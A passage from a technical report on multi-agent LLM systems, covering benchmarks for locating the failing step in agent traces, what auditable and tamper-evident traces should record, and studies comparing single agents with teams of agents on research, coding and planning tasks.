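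To find the step that caused a failure, *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 read the trace. A small network trained on 2,540 other runs then ranks the steps using the model's internal state. Jin and colleagues first found that decisive steps barely stood out from the others in the raw internal state, which seems to conflict with the probe results. Both findings can hold if the information is present but takes training to extract.

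### The current scores

The next table lists the best reported step accuracy for each benchmark. The figures for random guessing come from Jin and colleagues, who used slightly fewer runs in some cases.

| Benchmark | Best step accuracy | Method | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Captain-Agent's teams | 54.8% | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 16.4% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 36.2% | RAFFLES with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.8% |
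| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 35.7% | ReCast | 12.6% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 33.0% | Replay with GPT-4o | 5.9% |
| LongRCA Bench | 24.1% | RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not reported |
| AFTraj-2K | 84.1% | ReCast, trained on the same benchmark | 11.5% |
| Who&When Pro | 91.4% | ReCast, trained on the same benchmark | 25.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% on Magentic-One's failures, slightly better than RAFFLES, but judging by Zheng and colleagues' percentages, they tested it on only 28 of the runs. The replay score is older, and nobody has yet reported the same experiment with a current model. A stronger model would probably raise the score.

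The 91.4% is not good evidence that ReCast would work on a new system, because ReCast had trained on other failures from the same benchmark. A random guess is also right a quarter of the time on that benchmark, which suggests short runs with few steps to choose from. When ReCast trained on separate data, it scored 27% to 45% on Who&When and TraceElephant. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that another trained method identified the agent with 81.0% accuracy and the step with 63.3%, again on test runs similar to the training data. When Jin and colleagues tested ASCon on Who&When, it found the step in 26.3% of the failures by Captain-Agent's teams and 21.8% of Magentic-One's.

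For now, these programs are more useful for narrowing the search than for identifying the exact step. ReCast's first choice was right in 35.7% of Captain-Agent's failures, but the correct step was among its first five choices in 78.0%. A developer can read five steps much faster than the whole trace. The developer should still test the repair, because even when a program picks the same step as an expert, correcting that step may not fix the system. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test this for CoLFA.

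### What a trace has to record

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes auditing, the work of reconstructing what an agent did, from auditability, the property of a system that makes this work possible. Developers have to build in auditability before the run. The experiments above suggest that an auditable trace needs at least the following:

- The exact input to every model call, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and any summary that replaced earlier text.
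- Every output and tool call, with the raw result and any error. For web research this should include a copy of the page, since the live page may have changed by the time of the audit.
- The full history before each compaction, along with the summary that replaced it.
- The version of each model, the agents' prompts and tools, and the code that connects them. These records should make clear which agent was responsible for checking which results.
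- The final outcome and how someone judged it. Attribution was more accurate when the model had the correct answer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also asks developers to record how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These records can help an auditor find the right part of a trace. But an agent's explanation comes from the same model that made the decisions, so the auditor should check it against the inputs and tool results. Where several agents or organisations are involved, the Consensus makes whoever runs the orchestration responsible for keeping their records consistent.

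Storing the model's complete inputs needn't take much more space than storing the history. Most of what the model reads at each step is repeated from earlier steps, so a recorder can store each passage once and note which passages went into each call. Privacy is harder to handle. Chen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using public tasks and a browser without anyone's personal profile. A business serving real customers can't do that, so it would have to restrict access and remove sensitive details, which would make later audits somewhat harder.

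*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) notes that even when a trace shows every event, a reviewer still has to work out which ones support a particular conclusion. Its system keeps the original records and adds links from each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. For Eastmere, a reviewer could start from "5,000 litres per resident" and follow the links to the population figure and then to the page about the district. If a model creates the links, they may be wrong, so the reviewer also needs the original records.

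Finally, the auditor needs some assurance that nobody has altered the trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems it examined. A developer debugging their own system may not need such protection, but a customer or regulator relying on a company's records of its own agent does. The protection seems to add little delay. In *Auditable Agents*, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas an agent may wait seconds for each response from its model.

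## When dividing the work beats a single agent

A developer could avoid many handover and auditing problems by using one agent, so a second agent is worth adding only if it provides a benefit that one agent with the same tools and amount of computation can't.

### The case for division

The best reason to divide a task is to keep each agent's history short. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent whose sub-agents explore parts of a question in their own context windows and send back only the most important findings. Together the agents can read more than fits in one window, and the lead agent's own window is less cluttered.

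Sub-agents can also work at the same time. The lead agent starts three to five of them together, and each makes several tool calls at once. This parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided the work and found the correct answers, while a single agent searching slowly in sequence failed to find them.

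Specialised assistants each need fewer tools, so they have fewer tool descriptions to read and fewer chances to choose the wrong tool. The evidence for this advantage is weaker. Removing any one of Magentic-One's specialists made it perform much worse, but removing the browsing agent also removed the browser, so the result doesn't show that a browser needs its own agent.

Finally, a second agent can check the first one's work. Agents often overrate what they produce, especially in subjective tasks such as design. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ (2026), calls "separating the agent doing the work from the agent judging it" a strong remedy. In Rajasekaran's system, the evaluator opens the web pages another agent has built, tries them out and writes a critique for the next version.

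### The case against

A single agent has access to everything it has read and every choice it has made. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that agents need to share this context to be reliable. In his example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one sub-agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both sub-agents the full task prevents some misunderstandings, but their separate decisions about style may still conflict.

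Yan also describes an earlier division of labour that developers have largely abandoned. In 2024, many models were bad at editing code, so a large model described the change and a small one rewrote the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025, a single model more often decided on the edit and made it in one step.

Dividing the work also uses more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone, but this result doesn't separate the benefit of division from the benefit of using more tokens. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained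 80% of the variation in performance.

### An argument from information theory

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same budget. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to the single agent, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team pass on. The argument has four steps:

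1. The agents write their messages from the context, so $M = g(C)$, where $g$ may include some randomness.
2. Rewriting something can't add information about the answer. In symbols, $I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$, where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem.
3. The lowest possible error rate from the context is therefore no higher than the lowest possible from the messages: $P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$. Anyone who has the context could write the same messages and then answer from them.
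4. If the single agent uses its context perfectly and has as many thinking tokens as the team, it should do at least as well.

Suppose the planner in the Eastmere example needs to know whether 120,000 is the population of the town or the district. The answer is on the web page. If the message "120,000" leaves both possibilities equally likely, the page provides one bit of information about the question and the message provides none.

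Steps 2 and 3 are sound, but step 1 doesn't apply to every team. If an assistant opens a page that the single agent never reached, as usually happens in parallel web research, its report contains information that isn't in $C$, and we can't use the inequality to predict which system will do better.

Step 4 depends on how well real models use their context. The mathematics compares the best possible ways of answering, with no limit on computation, but a real model may get more from a good one-page summary than from 100,000 tokens of raw history. Tran and Kiela account for this by writing the context that the model can effectively use as $\tilde{C}_\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more damage. The theorem doesn't guarantee that $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ contains more information about the answer than $M$ does, so a team may outperform a single agent that uses its history badly enough.

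### Equal budgets in practice

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue, both of which require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all without tools.

The "sequential" design was the closest of the five team designs to a planner and an assistant. A planner splits the question into steps, and a series of workers carry them out, each with an equal share of the thinking budget. Every worker receives the original question, the whole plan and the earlier workers' outputs. A final agent states the answer. In "debate", two agents answer separately and criticise each other. In "roles", two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work on the question. The table gives average accuracy across the four models and both sets of questions.

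| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent beat the sequential team by one to four percentage points on average. The debate and role-based teams almost caught up at the highest budgets, but they used more of their budget. For Qwen3 on FRAMES with a 10,000-token budget, the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average, the debate team 4,061 and the role-based team 4,850. The budget also excludes the text each agent reads, which favors the teams in this comparison.

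Tran and Kiela say that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens, but their detailed results contain exceptions. With 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% on FRAMES as a sequential team and 60.0% alone. The Gemini comparisons are less exact because Google's software can depart from the thinking budget and reports token counts that don't match the visible reasoning. Some of the published confidence intervals also don't contain the score they belong to, so small differences are weak evidence.

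The two designs tended to fail in different ways. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, both were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124 and only the sequential team on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered. But it also drifted from the question more often, and in 23 cases its reasoning contained the right answer but its final response didn't.

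Newer models didn't give the sequential team an advantage. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a team.

### When a single agent can't use its context well

Tran and Kiela tested the assumption of perfect context use by corrupting Qwen3's reasoning before it wrote an answer. They replaced some of the text with random tokens, masked it, deleted it or added irrelevant sentences. These are the results on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens:

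| Change to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% replaced | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team overtook the single agent, as the theory allows, but only when most of the reasoning was masked or replaced with nonsense. Long histories don't usually look like that. The irrelevant sentences imitate a cluttered history better, and with those the single agent stayed ahead. However, thirty sentences are far less text than a long search accumulates. The researchers also corrupted only the model's own reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test how well a model finds a fact among 100,000 tokens of tool results.

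Xia and colleagues' study of search agents is better evidence that context rot is a reason to divide a long search. Sub-agents gave Qwen3.5 its largest gain on BrowseComp, but a single agent that trimmed and summarised its own history achieved about 70% of that gain with fewer tool calls.

### Which tasks gained and which lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied tasks in which agents use tools and respond to the results. The researchers, from Google and MIT, have since revised the paper to cover 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet families in five arrangements:

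- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three sub-agents over up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate as equals for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs agents that can also talk to each other.

The centralised arrangement is the closest to a planner with assistants. This table shows its average success rate on each of the six benchmarks:

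| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single | Centralised | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
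| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Independent agents did worst on PlanCraft, scoring 70.0% below the single agent. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents didn't help in general. On web research, decentralised teams did better than centralised ones, with a gain of 9.2%.

The Finance Agent tasks divide naturally among agents. One can research news and regulation while a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each action changes what the agent can do next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the material into place and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that all of them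 could already see.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the computation across arrangements, but other figures in their paper are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent had at most ten iterations, while three sub-agents, each with three iterations in each of five rounds, could have 45 in total. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. If the teams did use more computation, the loss on PlanCraft is even stronger evidence against dividing that kind of task, but the extra computation may explain part of the gain on Finance Agent.

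In the study's mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, giving the assistants a strong model and the planner a cheap one worked slightly better than the common practice of doing the opposite. A GPT-5 nano orchestrator with GPT-5 sub-agents scored 21%, compared with 19% the other way round, and the Claude and Gemini teams showed five-point gaps in the same direction. With about 100 questions, these differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to test both arrangements before using a cheaper model for the agents that read the sources.

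### How firm is the 45% threshold?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings negative returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. There is less room for improvement at that point, but the coordination costs just as much. They derive the threshold from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. The estimated benefit of more agents is 0.040, minus 0.236 times the single agent's success rate in standardised units. It reaches zero at

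$$P^*_{\text{single}} = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17,$$

which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

This is a rough guide at best. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 is statistically significant in the basic analysis ($p = 0.004$), but not after accounting for similarity among results from the same benchmark ($p = 0.105$).

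The paper still calls this saturation effect its most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor under the stricter analysis. That mainly shows that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a team. Arrangements that amplify errors more also tend to lose more where single agents do well, and this related result holds under the stricter analysis. It supports the general idea of saturation but doesn't establish a threshold. The benchmark averages don't fit the rule neatly either. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on WorkBench, where single agents already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams lost on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored only 34.4%.

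The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it ($R^2 = 0.373$). A much simpler equation that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. Kim and colleagues also report that the full equation correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. But for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted every time that the hybrid arrangement would be best, and it never was.

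Those three models are also the most recent in the study, and their results favour division more than the averages do:

| Model | Single | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

All three models did better with an orchestrator, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.2 gained only three points, while the Gemini models had more room to improve because they did worse alone. Developers therefore can't assume that better models make teams unnecessary for web research, although this comparison has the same problem with unequal turns as the main one.

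### Two meanings of error amplification

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be multiples of the single-agent failure rate. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so no team could fail 17 times as often.

Kim and colleagues use two measures. The task-level measure compares failure rates:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}},$$

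where $P$ is the share of tasks solved. They put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper imply slightly less, with independent agents failing on 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failing almost exactly as often as single agents.

The 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the text of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Decentralised teams score 7.8 on it and hybrid teams 5.1. The definition is hard to apply to independent agents, which never coordinate, and the same paper records no coordination failures for them. In the regression, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success ($p = 0.658$).

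Factual error rates are more useful evidence for a second check. When agents reviewed each other's work, the rate was on average 22.7% lower than for single agents, and it was 31.4% lower on Finance Agent, whose numerical answers are easier to verify. Independent agents, which did not review each other's work, made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents.

### How the developers' positions have changed

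The accounts that Anthropic and Cognition published a day apart in June 2025 mostly described different work, though they seemed to disagree. Anthropic's sub-agents searched for information, and the company said that most coding was a poor fit for teams of agents because fewer parts of it can be done in parallel. Cognition's Yan objected mainly to agents making separate changes to the same product. He approved of how Claude Code worked at the time, with sub-agents answering questions and one agent writing the code.

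Anthropic also found that delegation needs careful instructions. Early versions of its system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers then had the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits, and told it to use one agent for a simple fact and more than ten only for complex research.

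Yan (2026) takes a softer position in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that teams of agents now work at Cognition as long as only one agent makes changes and the others advise or check. In one arrangement, a review agent examines Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer does best when it starts without Devin's history, an exception to Yan's earlier rule that agents should share full traces. Without that history, the reviewer has less text to read and is more likely to question an instruction that Devin simply followed. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which reported bugs to fix.

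In another arrangement, a smaller, cheaper model could consult a stronger one. This brought only small gains at first, because the weaker model was poor at identifying when it needed help and what to request. Pairing two strong models worked better. Cognition also offers a manager agent that divides large projects among other copies of Devin. Yan says that these managers tended to give overly detailed instructions without knowing the code well, and wrongly treated the other agents as having the same information. The article doesn't compare any of these systems with a single agent using the same number of tokens, so it is more useful for deciding how to coordinate several agents than whether to use them.

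Anthropic has moved somewhat toward single agents. In its January guide, *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), it says that single agents handle most business workflows effectively. In *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, panicdev (2026) quotes a passage from the guide saying that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs before finding that better prompts for one agent worked equally well.

Anthropic still divides some long projects. In March 2026, it described a planner, a generator and an evaluator that built complete applications over several hours. But its *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that each such design relies on assumptions about what a model can't do alone, which go out of date. For example, engineers had added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit.

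The most recent advice, which Anthropic published on October 22, 2026, covers when to merge sub-agents back into the main agent. Anthropic says that using fewer sub-agents, and letting one agent load information and tools as needed, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. This is a developer's judgement about its own models, and the controlled studies by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela don't yet include models from the second half of 2026. Agent teams built for weaker models may well be worth retesting against a single agent.

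### Choosing between one agent and two

The original Eastmere question suits a single agent. Most of its twelve steps depend on earlier ones, the whole history takes only 78,000 tokens, and the most likely serious mistake is dropping the word "District" from a message. A second agent would be most useful at the end, as a reviewer that opens the two sources and checks the figures against them.

Suppose someone wants the same figure for 40 towns. One agent that kept everything would need 480 steps and 3.1 million tokens of history, about three times the size of a million-token window. Forty assistants could each handle one town with a short history, and no town's answer would depend on another's. Each assistant should do all twelve steps for its town, so that no agent has to pass the population to another before the division.

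Even here, a simple program could run the same agent 40 times without a planner. A planner becomes useful when nobody knows the list of subtasks in advance, or when early results change what the other assistants should look for. For instance, if three of the towns share a water company, a planner can send one assistant to find that company's report for all three.

Dividing the work calls for more caution when the result is one connected piece, such as a program. Assistants can search the code, look things up and review changes, while one agent makes the edits. Having several agents write makes sense only if the parts have clear boundaries and the planner has already made the decisions that affect more than one part, such as how the bird in Flappy Bird should look and move.

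A fair comparison would give the single agent the same tools and as many tokens as the whole team, including the tokens spent on messages. It should also let the single agent summarise its history and check its answer in a fresh context. If the team still does better, or does as well in much less time, dividing the work is probably worth the extra handovers.
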